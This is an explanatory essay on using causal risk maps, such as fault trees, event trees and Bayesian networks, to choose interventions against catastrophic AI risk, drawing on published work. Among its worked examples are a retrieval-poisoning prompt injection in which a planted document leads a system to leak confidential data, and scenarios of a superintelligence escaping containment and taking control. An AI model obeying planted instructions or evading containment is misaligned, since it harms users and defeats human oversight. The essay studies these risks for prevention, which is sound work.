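# Causal mapping of risk factors for choosing where to intervene on AI risk

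## What a causal risk map is and what it is meant to decide

A causal risk map is a diagram or model of how conditions and events affect one another and lead to a defined harm. Engineers have drawn them for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Researchers now draw them for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, such as an engineered pandemic started with an AI model's help, or a loss of human control over AI systems. People usually draw one because they don't have the money or authority to carry out every available measure and want to know which would lower the total risk most.

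A foundation with 20 million dollars to spend on preventing AI catastrophe could pay for better security at AI companies, so that thieves find it harder to copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever has them can run it). Or it could help firms that make DNA to order check who is buying what, fund researchers who test whether models deceive their users, or keep open an informal channel between American and Chinese officials. A regulator faces a similar choice about how to use its authority, because each new rule takes up staff and political goodwill. Each of these measures plausibly reduces some risk, but they act at very different points in the chain of events that leads to harm, and a few affect several kinds of catastrophe. This makes them hard to compare without some picture of how the risk comes about.

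### Hazards, factors and controls

Suppose a model can coach someone without laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. That capability is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the hazard from the *harm*, the adverse outcome that actually occurs, which here is mass death. A *risk scenario* is a sequence of causal steps from hazard to harm. In this case, a group obtains the model, bypasses its safeguards to get usable instructions, orders the DNA, grows the virus and releases it.

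A *risk factor* is a condition that raises the probability or severity of the harm without being the harm itself. Weak security at the developer is a risk factor because thieves who copy the weights can train the safeguards out of their copy. A *protective factor* lowers the probability or severity of the harm. For example, if public health laboratories spot new outbreaks within days, fewer people die from any given release of an AI-designed virus.

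A *control* is a measure meant to change a risk factor or block a step in a scenario, and a *control point* is a place on the map where a control can act. In this scenario, the DNA order is a control point, and a legal duty on suppliers to screen orders would be a control there. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. The screening duty would leave some residual risk, because a few suppliers would ignore it and a few groups can make their own DNA.

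What the foundation wants to find is *leverage*, the fall in total risk from an achievable change at a control point, per unit of effort:

$$\text{leverage} = \frac{\text{baseline risk} - \text{risk after the change}}{\text{effort}}$$

Baseline risk is the risk before the change under study. Total risk is the probability that the harm happens through any scenario on the map, weighted by severity where severity varies. In a made-up example, if $5 million of help with DNA screening reduced total risk from 10% to 9.9%, the leverage would be 0.02 percentage points per million dollars.

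### Ord's risk factors

The best-known account of risk factors in the study of existential risks comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential risks as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more probable, or leave people less able to respond to one. He calls a protective factor a *security factor*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies Ord's definition of a risk factor to AI systems that exist already or soon will, so AI can appear on a map as a factor as well as a hazard.

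Ord explained how he measures a factor's importance to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. People usually divide the total existential risk by its direct cause, with so much for asteroids, so much for pandemics, so much for AI. Ord cuts it another way. He imagines a button that would make it certain that no great powers go to war with each other this century, and asks how far the total risk would fall if somebody pressed it. With $X$ for an existential catastrophe within the century and $F$ for the factor, his question comes to

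$$\text{importance of } F = \Pr(X \mid F \text{ as it is now}) - \Pr(X \mid F \text{ removed})$$

For a security factor, one asks instead how far the risk would fall if the factor were greater. He suggests better education as a possible example.

Ord guesses that removing the threat of great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the century. He puts the total at one in six, so that threat accounts for about one in sixty. He puts all natural risks combined at not much more than one in 10,000. These are one philosopher's estimates from 2020, and most of them rest on judgement, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, so the comparison doesn't need much precision. It changes what counts as work on existential risk, because someone who tries to ease tension between the United States and China may do more to reduce that risk than someone who tracks asteroids.

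The measure puts risks and risk factors in the same unit, so one can compare them directly, but one can't add them up. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if thieves copy a model's weights and DNA suppliers also fail to screen their orders. Removing either condition eliminates the whole risk, so each factor accounts for 100% of it, and together they account for 200%. The total can exceed 100% because Ord's question is about removing one factor while all the others stay in place. Once one of these two factors is gone, removing the other would not reduce the risk further, so anyone who plans several interventions has to recalculate after each one.

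The forum comment *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* objects to the distinction between existential risks (x-risks) and risk factors. It points out that if $Y$ makes $X$ more probable, then $X$ also makes $Y$ more probable, because both statements mean only that the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Probability alone therefore can't show which is the factor and which is the risk. This is correct about correlation, but I think it overlooks what happens when someone intervenes.

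News that a model has been stolen is evidence that the developer's security was weak, but arresting the thieves beforehand would not have made the security any stronger. Security affects theft and not the reverse, so a map has an arrow from security to theft. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. In his notation, the second term of Ord's measure would be $\Pr(X \mid do(F \text{ removed}))$, where *do* means that someone has set the factor rather than merely observed it.

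According to the same comment, one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, with climate change as the usual example. Ord's estimates support this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that climate change has about a one in a thousand chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that its contribution as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%, mostly because it strains governments and international relations that also have other dangers to deal with. On a map, climate change would have more than one path to the harm.

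Ord was sceptical of the popular practice of making such indirect paths look large by imagining two disasters striking together. Two independent events with a chance of one in a hundred each coincide only once in 10,000 times. The risk is large only if the events are strongly correlated or if one factor acts on a risk that is already large. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 10%, multiplying an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a one in five chance that they then lose control of the future. If the strain from climate change has raised that risk by a tenth, removing the strain would bring it down from 10% to about 9.1%. A modest effect on one large risk would then account for nearly a percentage point, close to the top of Ord's range. He offered such combinations as sketches, and mentioned that researchers at the Centre for the Study of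 Existential Risk in Cambridge think climate change matters much more than he does, largely through indirect paths.

Importance in Ord's sense doesn't measure leverage, because nobody can simply eliminate a risk or risk factor. A diplomatic programme that reduced the threat of great-power war by a hundredth would remove about 0.017 percentage points of existential risk, if the risk falls in proportion, while a technical measure that reduced the risk from unaligned AI by a hundredth would remove 0.1 points. Which is the better investment also depends on what each reduction costs, which the importance figures don't include. Ord called the idea of risk factors dangerous for a related reason. Almost everything that people already value, including education, can pass for a security factor, and he worried that people would use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. He suggests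 multiplying importance by how tractable and how neglected the problem is, and then looking at the particular opportunity, since some opportunities can be a hundred times better than others.

### Controlling factors one at a time

Most organisations manage risk with a list rather than a causal map. They rate each risk and assign a measure to address it, often with a named person responsible. The British government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, rates threats from pandemics to cyber attacks and plots them on a grid of likelihood against impact. This approach is quick, doesn't require anyone to agree on a causal model, and makes it easy to spot a risk that has no measure.

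The safety frameworks of AI companies follow much the same pattern. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and companies have since published their own frameworks. A typical framework lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or skill at cyber attacks, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its models against the thresholds to get the ratings, and the measures are the safeguards it adds when a model crosses a threshold.

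Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk and doesn't measure it. Two models could have the same score on a virology test, but if one runs behind a monitored service and anyone can download the other, the chance that somebody does harm with the second may be far higher. A score is therefore one input to a risk model, which also needs to cover who might attack, what they would attack and by which path. As Touzet and colleagues read it, developers' published risk estimation is largely limited to capability measurements.

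Jackson and colleagues trace thresholds to a tradition that includes the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, in which some risks are intolerable and call for prohibition regardless of the trade-offs. A threshold can still be a good way to decide whether a company may release a model at all, but it is much less help to the foundation deciding how to spend 20 million dollars.

A list with one row per danger can't show shared causes or interactions. A shared cause is a single factor that acts on several scenarios or several controls at once. For example, a rush to beat a competitor's launch can cut short both safety tests and security work. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. DNA screening, for instance, becomes far more valuable once thieves have a copy of an AI model's weights.

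### The EU Code of Practice

The choice of method now has legal weight for developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can meet them. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for systemic risk estimation and, in Measure 3.3, systemic risk modelling. This process applies whenever a provider makes a major deployment decision, for example before it releases a new model in the EU or significantly updates an existing one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough developers adopt the Code.

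Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often need to be at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase, and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments also leave the details of method open. Developers who want to comply and the officials who check their results therefore have to decide what counts as a good model of the risk.

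Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two leading candidate methods. One builds individual scenarios and estimates how likely and how harmful each is. The other derives risk thresholds from a Bayesian network, a graph without loops in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Neither method is a finished standard. The nuclear industry's older methods assume that analysts can specify most failures in advance, so they are a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything. The literature on catastrophic AI risk offers increasingly detailed scenarios but few ways to estimate their probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that this makes it hard to use for prioritizing mitigations.

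In rough outline, the analyst fixes the outcome, draws the map and uses estimated probabilities to rank the control points by leverage. The analyst then tests whether the ranking holds up when the numbers or the arrows change. Whoever has the money or authority chooses among the leading candidates, considering cost and how companies, governments and attackers will react. They then combine the chosen controls, allowing for ways the controls can fail together, and estimate the residual risk.

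## Setting the outcome and tracing the events that lead to it

Before drawing the map, the analyst has to decide what counts as the harm, how severe it must be, by when it must happen and who will use the map. Definitions of an AI catastrophe vary widely. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A cyber attack that shut down hospitals across one region could meet SB 53's threshold but fall far below Chin's, so a map for SB 53 needs scenarios that a map using Chin's definition can leave out.

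The time horizon matters partly because small yearly risks accumulate. If the yearly probability is always $p$ and the years are independent, the probability over $T$ years is $1-(1-p)^T$. A yearly risk of 1% comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. The horizon also limits which measures can affect the outcome. For example, a fellowship whose graduates start useful research in five years has no leverage on a map that covers only two years.

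What a map treats as a choice depends on who is using it. Analysts can add interventions with an *influence diagram*, which has decision nodes for what the user can choose and chance nodes for what the user can't. Publishing a model's weights is a decision for its developer but a chance event for the foundation with 20 million dollars, whose grants might make it somewhat less likely. For a similar reason, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran leaned towards several risk models rather than one. A model for checking whether a risk has crossed a threshold has to be clear around that threshold, while a model for choosing mitigations has to get the causal paths right.

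The definition of the harm can change which controls look worthwhile. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, study cases in which an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, takes control from humanity. They assume that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself, but otherwise leave "catastrophe" undefined. They call this assumption contestable and adopt it because much of the discussion of superintelligence does. A catastrophe in their model therefore requires the superintelligence to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough of a lead to dominate the world completely, and then to act unsafely.

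In a hypothetical case, a superintelligence has a 20% chance of gaining the advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance of acting unsafely, so the risk is 10%. Research on safer goals that reduces the 50% to 40% lowers the risk to 8%. If the decision-maker instead regards the loss of control as the catastrophe, the risk is 20%, and the same research doesn't reduce it because the superintelligence's later behaviour no longer affects whether the catastrophe occurs. Only controls that prevent or contain the superintelligence would reduce this risk. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still recommend opposite investments because they chose different outcomes.

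### Choosing scenarios

Nobody can model every route to the harm, so the analyst has to pick some. One place to start is a broad catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists many potential and observed risks from AI. Catalogues help analysts spot gaps, and for this reason Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend typologies and taxonomies of risk to AI developers. They mention that risk managers elsewhere consider them a must-have. But a catalogue entry usually names a danger without describing the steps that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues also note that many entries in the MIT repository overlap. An analyst who estimated the risk from each entry and added up the results would count some catastrophes several times.

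A narrower approach is to sort scenarios by who attacks (the actor), what they attack (the target) and how (the vector). Jackson and colleagues describe how Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, use such dimensions to select representative scenarios. Other researchers have since used the method to build a suite of cyber models. Three types of attacker, four types of target and five means of attack would give 60 combinations. Many make little sense, and the analyst can group the rest and model one from each group. Sorting scenarios this way makes gaps obvious, such as when every scenario on the map involves a criminal gang and none involves a state.

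Threat modelling also presupposes an attacker. Chin avoids the term because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor, and instead sorts risks by seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or many cause it, and whether it follows directly or as a reaction to some earlier effect. Chin then picked six risks. Leading developers already test for three of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and sudden loss of control. Chin included the other three (gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict) because they combine the dimensions differently. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing six similar risks, although Chin describes the dimensions as subjective and the selection as non-exhaustive.

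Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system. They divide its "aspects" into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as virology or computer security
- affordances, the inputs, connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm would fall

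Each category branches into groups, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards, for five levels in all. The assessor takes each aspect in turn, holds the others fixed, and imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system to see what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this *bottleneck analysis*. The assessor also considers competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and incompetence, where it fails at something people want. The assessor then considers combinations of aspects. For example, logical reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might each be tolerable alone, but together they could let a system plan a sophisticated attack.

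The assessor then traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, the system retrieves the document while answering a routine query, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. They divide such a pathway into six elements: the source aspect, the hazard next to it, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms that spread or amplify the risk between steps, the last hazard before the harm, and the domain where the harm occurs. They recommend tracing the pathway in both directions, because starting from the harm may reveal a cause that starting from the capability would miss.

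Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable when the main danger is omitting a scenario. The breadth is less certain at the lower levels, where they supply only illustrative hazards and the assessor has to add those specific to the system. The categories also overlap by design, so one scenario can appear under several aspects, and somebody has to merge the duplicates before calculating a total. Their workbook was still in initial user testing in 2025, so wider coverage was a design goal and not yet a measured result. The method suits a developer assessing a particular model better than it suits the foundation, because an arms race between states isn't an aspect of any one system.

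Whichever method the analyst uses, some scenarios will be missing. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are all the scenarios that lead to the harm and the map includes only the first $k$, then

$$\Pr(S_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } S_k) \le \Pr(S_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } S_n)$$

because adding another way for something to happen can't make it less likely. The total on an incomplete map is therefore a lower bound on the risk, as long as the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. Jackson and colleagues think that many current methods may produce only such lower bounds. Even cybersecurity, with its established taxonomies, has partial coverage, and there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. A developer can't use a lower bound to show that a model is safe.

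Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds may still be good enough for setting priorities among mitigations, but this depends on which scenarios the map omits. A control that works mainly on the omitted scenarios can rank far too low, even if every number on the map is correct, because the map leaves out its effect on them. For example, if half the omitted risk comes from accidents, a map of deliberate attacks will favour measures against attackers.

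### Fault trees and event trees

After choosing scenarios, the analyst works out which events have to happen for each one to end in harm. Safety engineers have two standard diagrams for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply both on a large scale, using them to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A *fault tree* runs backward from the harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top, works out what could cause it directly, does the same for each of those causes, and stops at events simple enough to estimate. Logic gates connect each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

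$$\Pr(\text{AND}) = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

$$\Pr(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The OR formula works by subtraction: the event fails to happen only if every one of its causes fails to happen.

In a simplified version of the engineered pandemic, with made-up numbers, a group needs usable instructions from a model AND the DNA for the virus. It gets the instructions if it steals the weights (10%) OR jailbreaks the public version (20%). It gets the DNA if a supplier fails to screen the order (30%) OR the group can make its own (5%). The chance of instructions is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$, and the chance of DNA is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.95 = 33.5\%$. The chance of both is about 9.4%.

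A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together suffice for the harm, but would no longer suffice if any one of them were removed. This tree has four: theft with failed screening, theft with home-made DNA, bypassed safeguards with failed screening, and bypassed safeguards with home-made DNA. An analyst can use these sets to assess controls without estimating any probabilities. For example, perfect screening would break the two sets that contain failed screening but leave the two that contain home-made DNA. If one event appeared in every cut set, preventing it would prevent the harm.

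An *event tree* starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branches at each point where a safeguard works or fails. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer has a 70% chance of noticing within a day. If it does, the authorities stop the thieves from using the model half the time. If it doesn't, the authorities stop them only 10% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives a 35% chance that the developer notices within a day but the thieves still use the model, and a 27% chance that it doesn't notice within a day and they use the model, so the theft succeeds in 62% of cases. If thefts happen once every 50 years on average, successful thefts happen about once every 80 years.

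The event tree handles dependence more easily than the gate formulas above, because each branch's probability is conditional on the events before it. In a fault tree, the analyst has to remember to use conditional probabilities. If events $A$ and $B$ are not independent, the probability at an AND gate is $\Pr(A) \times \Pr(B \mid A)$, where the second term is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If the same factor affects many events, a Bayesian network is usually a better tool.

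Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees on their own can give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks. These diagrams treat every cause as a binary event in a linear sequence, whereas the risks involve technical, economic and political factors that interact. They prefer methods such as the bow tie, which combines causes, consequences and controls, although they concede that it shares the simplicity of the fault tree and event tree that form its two halves. The problem is more serious for some scenarios than others. A binary event can represent a theft of model weights, but a race between AI companies varies in intensity and reinforces itself, so a yes-or-no box labelled "race" would leave out most of what matters about it.

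### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for a catastrophe from superintelligence and used an influence diagram to attach interventions to the tree. They took the tree's structure from the published literature, much of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the scenario, humans build a *seed AI*, which can improve its own software or hardware. It produces successively more intelligent AIs, a process known as *takeoff*, until at least one is superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes a catastrophe.

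For this to happen, six conditions must all hold, so an AND relation connects them. The first three in the table below give the superintelligence its advantage, and the other three make it act unsafely.

| Condition | Intervention options on the diagrams |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | None |
| Humans create a seed AI | Boards that review the risk of research projects |
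| Containment fails | Review boards; enhancing human abilities; confining the AI; using other AIs to restrain it |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

Further layers of the tree break down some of these conditions. Humans can create a seed AI by a new design, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital description, and running that description as a simulation. Several levels of the tree have a catch-all branch for possibilities nobody has thought of. Large language models, which most leading developers have since built on, have no separate branch and would go under a general heading or a catch-all. A catch-all keeps the logic complete, but it doesn't help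 the analyst estimate a probability or find a control.

Barrett and Baum attach each intervention to the lowest events it might affect, because its effect may differ between events. Review boards might work well on a large dedicated project but badly on an AI that emerges from networks already in use. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one, so the arrows from that option lead only to the slow routes. Encouraging safety research has arrows to 30 events, because there are three types of attempt at safe goals (by mathematical proof, by training during takeoff, or by other means), each can fail in five ways, and each failure can come before or during takeoff. They also mention side effects, such as the possibility that enhanced humans would themselves create an unsafe superintelligence. They present the arrows as illustrative, so an empty cell in the table doesn't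 mean nothing could be done about that condition.

The gates are sometimes harder to settle than the events. Barrett and Baum list four types of safety measure to build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same during self-improvement. They don't know whether any one measure is enough or whether the AI needs all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. If one success is enough, the attempt to make the AI safe fails only when all four measures fail, which has a probability of $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If all four must succeed, the probability of failure is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. Refining the individual estimates is unlikely to change the result as much as the choice of gate does. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate.

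Modelers can also misstate a gate by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they describe this as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result. The second version fits the rest of the model, because a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50% chance, an OR gate would give 75% and an AND gate 25%.

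Barrett and Baum deliberately left probabilities out of the model because they considered many of the parameters highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take substantial research. They wanted someone to do that research, and saw the uncertainty as a reason to proceed carefully rather than to stop. Even without numbers, the tree supports one conclusion about priorities. The probability of an AND gate is a product, so reducing the probability of any one condition by a tenth, with the others unchanged, reduces the whole risk by a tenth. This means an unlikely condition is no better a target than a likely one. The best target is the condition whose probability can be reduced by the largest proportion for a given effort, and the tree alone can't show which one that is.

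### Routes that skip a step

Michael Aird drew causal diagrams in 2020 for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk. They cover a wider class of catastrophes in less detail. The main diagram begins with research that produces hazardous information, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. The information spreads, someone uses it, and a harmful event follows. The event leads to a collapse of civilisation across most of the world, which leads to an existential catastrophe.

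Different interventions act on different steps. Publication norms and better information security affect what people discover and who learns of it. Restricting access to equipment makes the information harder to use. After the harmful event, refuges for survivors or rapid development of treatments can keep a disaster from becoming a collapse, and seed banks can help people recover from a collapse. Aird calls measures before the harmful event *prevention* and measures between the event and a collapse *mitigation*.

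He then adds three routes that bypass steps that looked necessary in the original chain. Military scientists could release a pathogen they had developed themselves, so the information would not have to spread. A pathogen could escape from a laboratory, so nobody would have to use it on purpose. A sufficiently bad event, such as a physics experiment that makes life on Earth impossible, could end in existential catastrophe without a period of collapse. Aird warns that estimates and interventions that ignore these routes "could be fatally misguided".

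Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a line of research has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through published results and a separate 3% chance of causing one through a laboratory accident. On a map without the accident route, strict publication rules could remove all the risk, and safer laboratories would not reduce it. On the complete map, the rules could remove at most two-fifths of the risk, and safer laboratories could reduce the rest. The rules prevent the same 2% on either map, but the incomplete map understates the remaining risk and the value of every intervention that acts on the missing route.

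Aird adds separate starting points for nuclear war and similar human actions, and for natural events such as asteroid strikes. These must be prevented in quite different ways, but the later steps look much alike, so refuges could help against many of them. His diagrams contain no estimates, and they are not designed for slow catastrophes, feedback from later steps to earlier ones, or futures in which humanity survives but never achieves much of its potential. He suggests using them as a first sketch and then adding detail for the particular risk.

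### Six pathways from AI to catastrophe

Chin maps one illustrative pathway for each of the six risks and separates measures that act upstream, near the source, from those that act downstream, near the harm.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Suggested interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death | Limit the capabilities of biological design tools; make a pandemic less likely or less severe |
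| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber skills | A cyber attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains; conflict | Limit capabilities; strengthen defences; contain the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Halt development before AI research becomes dangerously automated |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy | Manage how AI enters society; meet people's economic needs |
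| Environmental damage | Energy-intensive data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | More efficient computing; clean energy; carbon removal |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War | Manage relations between states |

In the pathway for gradual loss of control, companies develop AIs that are good at a wide range of tasks. Because the AIs are useful, people adopt them widely. Companies then replace workers with AI, and more and more people can't find paid work. Eventually many can't afford what they need to survive, and humans lose their autonomy in an economy that AI dominates. Chin sees little room for control early in the pathway, since hardly anyone wants to prevent AIs from being useful. The controls have to come later, in how society integrates AI and supports people without work.

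The last link is weaker than the others because poverty and loss of autonomy are different harms, and a government could prevent one without the other. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, nobody would go hungry, but people whose labour nobody needs might still lose most of their influence over the economy and the state. An analyst who chose "people can't afford basic needs" as the outcome would judge the payments a success, while one who chose "people lose control over their future" might find that the payments did little.

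Some of the pathways can support much stronger conclusions than others. The biological pathway draws on published chains of steps, and Chin notes that experts disagree about how much language models alone add to them. The pathway for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who worry about this risk tend to focus more on preventing a misaligned superintelligence than on how exactly it would do harm. The environmental pathway has no single triggering event, because the damage builds up over time. In the geopolitical pathway, almost anything could be the trigger, so controlling any one trigger would achieve little.

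Chin pairs every pathway with a historical precedent, such as the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, or the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which interacting trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion in value within half an hour before prices recovered. The precedents make some of the steps more believable, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely the full sequence is, and the flash crash, unlike a lasting loss of control, reversed itself. Chin assigns no probabilities and says that each pathway is only one scenario among many. The six pathways also overlap in practice. An AI race could provoke a conflict in which one side launches an AI-enabled cyber attack, and if that catastrophe also involved loss of control over weapons, it would belong in three rows of the table.

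### Whether the six conditions are all necessary

These alternative routes are a reason to re-examine the six conditions that Barrett and Baum join with AND. The condition that superintelligence is possible is redundant because they define a seed AI as one that can become superintelligent through self-improvement. If humans create a seed AI, superintelligence by that route must be possible. Someone who is 50% sure that it is possible, and whose 50% estimate for creation already accounts for that doubt, would count the doubt twice by multiplying the two.

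The condition about deterrence may also be redundant. Deterring an agent means persuading it that an action is against its own interest, and Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a superintelligence that has a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the condition has a probability of 1 once the advantage exists.

The other conditions are distinct, but they probably aren't independent. If human attempts at safe goals fail because the problem is much harder than researchers expected, that is also evidence that the AI won't make its own goals safe. The analyst should therefore estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions have been met. Six independent conditions at 50% each give a risk of 1.6%, but if the first has a probability of 50% and each of the others has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the risk is about 16%. Splitting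 a scenario into more steps makes it look less likely if the analyst estimates each step as though it were independent.

A catastrophe could also happen without some of these conditions being met. A superintelligence doesn't have to come from a seed AI that improves itself, because human researchers might build each generation. Barrett and Baum deliberately exclude that case by restricting their model to self-improvement. An AI with safe goals could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to look for this kind of incompetence. Barrett and Baum's model has no clear place for such a mistake because it derives unsafe actions from unsafe goals. A group that wanted a catastrophe could also build an AI to cause one. The tree can include this as a case in which nobody tries to make the goals safe, but the attached remedy, more safety research, would do little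 to stop people who don't want a safe AI.

For the scenario that Barrett and Baum chose, then, four of the six conditions matter most, and these are necessary only if "unsafe goals" is broad enough to cover mistakes and malice. If the outcome is an AI catastrophe of any kind, none of the six is necessary. A terrorist with help from a virology model could cause a catastrophe without a superintelligence, and so could a government that starts a war over who will build one. The tree would then be a single branch under an OR gate, beside branches for misuse, gradual loss of control and war. Perfect containment of superintelligence would remove that branch but leave the risk from the others unchanged.

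## Mapping influences, shared causes and feedback

Different kinds of catastrophe often share causes, but a tree that gives each kind its own branch makes them look independent. A race between AI companies, for example, can raise the risks from misuse, loss of control and war, yet it isn't a step in any one sequence. In an event tree, the analyst has to include its effect in the probabilities on every branch, and a reader can't see that a change in the race would alter them all.

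Ignoring such a shared cause also distorts the total. In a made-up case, there is a 50% chance that a company is rushing. If it is, its testers have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and its monitoring of users has a separate 50% chance of failing. If it isn't, each chance is 10%. Harm requires both failures. Each failure has an overall probability of 30%, so an analyst who treats them as independent gets 9%. The right answer is 13%, because the failures tend to happen at the same companies:

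$$0.5 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.13$$

An event tree can reach 13% if it branches on the rush first, but with a dozen yes-or-no background conditions, it would need 4,096 copies of everything that follows. Touzet and colleagues observe that the public literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events.

Event trees also run in one direction, so they can't show effects that influence their own causes. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who try to get phishing emails past an AI detector. If their first 100 attempts fail, they use what they learned to design the next one. The detector changes the attack, which then changes how well the detector works.

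### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include a shared cause once and connect it to everything it affects. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its *parents*, and each variable's table gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$, the probability of any complete state of the network is

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

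This is the network's *factorisation*. For the company above, let $R$ be the rush, $D$ the missed flaw, $M$ the monitoring failure and $H$ the harm. Arrows run from $R$ to $D$ and $M$, and from both of those to $H$, so

$$\Pr(R, D, M, H) = \Pr(R)\,\Pr(D \mid R)\,\Pr(M \mid R)\,\Pr(H \mid D, M)$$

In the last table, harm has a probability of 1 if both failures happen and 0 otherwise. This table represents an AND gate, and analysts can convert any ordinary fault tree into a Bayesian network by writing each gate as a table of this kind.

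The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the diagram. The lack of an arrow between $D$ and $M$ means that anyone who already knows whether the company rushed learns nothing about its monitoring from hearing that its testers missed a flaw. Such assumptions keep the model manageable. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million possible combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160 probabilities, which someone still has to estimate. Wrongly omitting an arrow can also bias the result in the same way as leaving out the rush did.

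The arrows in a Bayesian network don't have to represent causes. If the arrow from weak security to theft is reversed, the network can still describe exactly the same probabilities and predict equally well, but it would mislead anyone who used it to choose controls.

### Observing a variable and setting it

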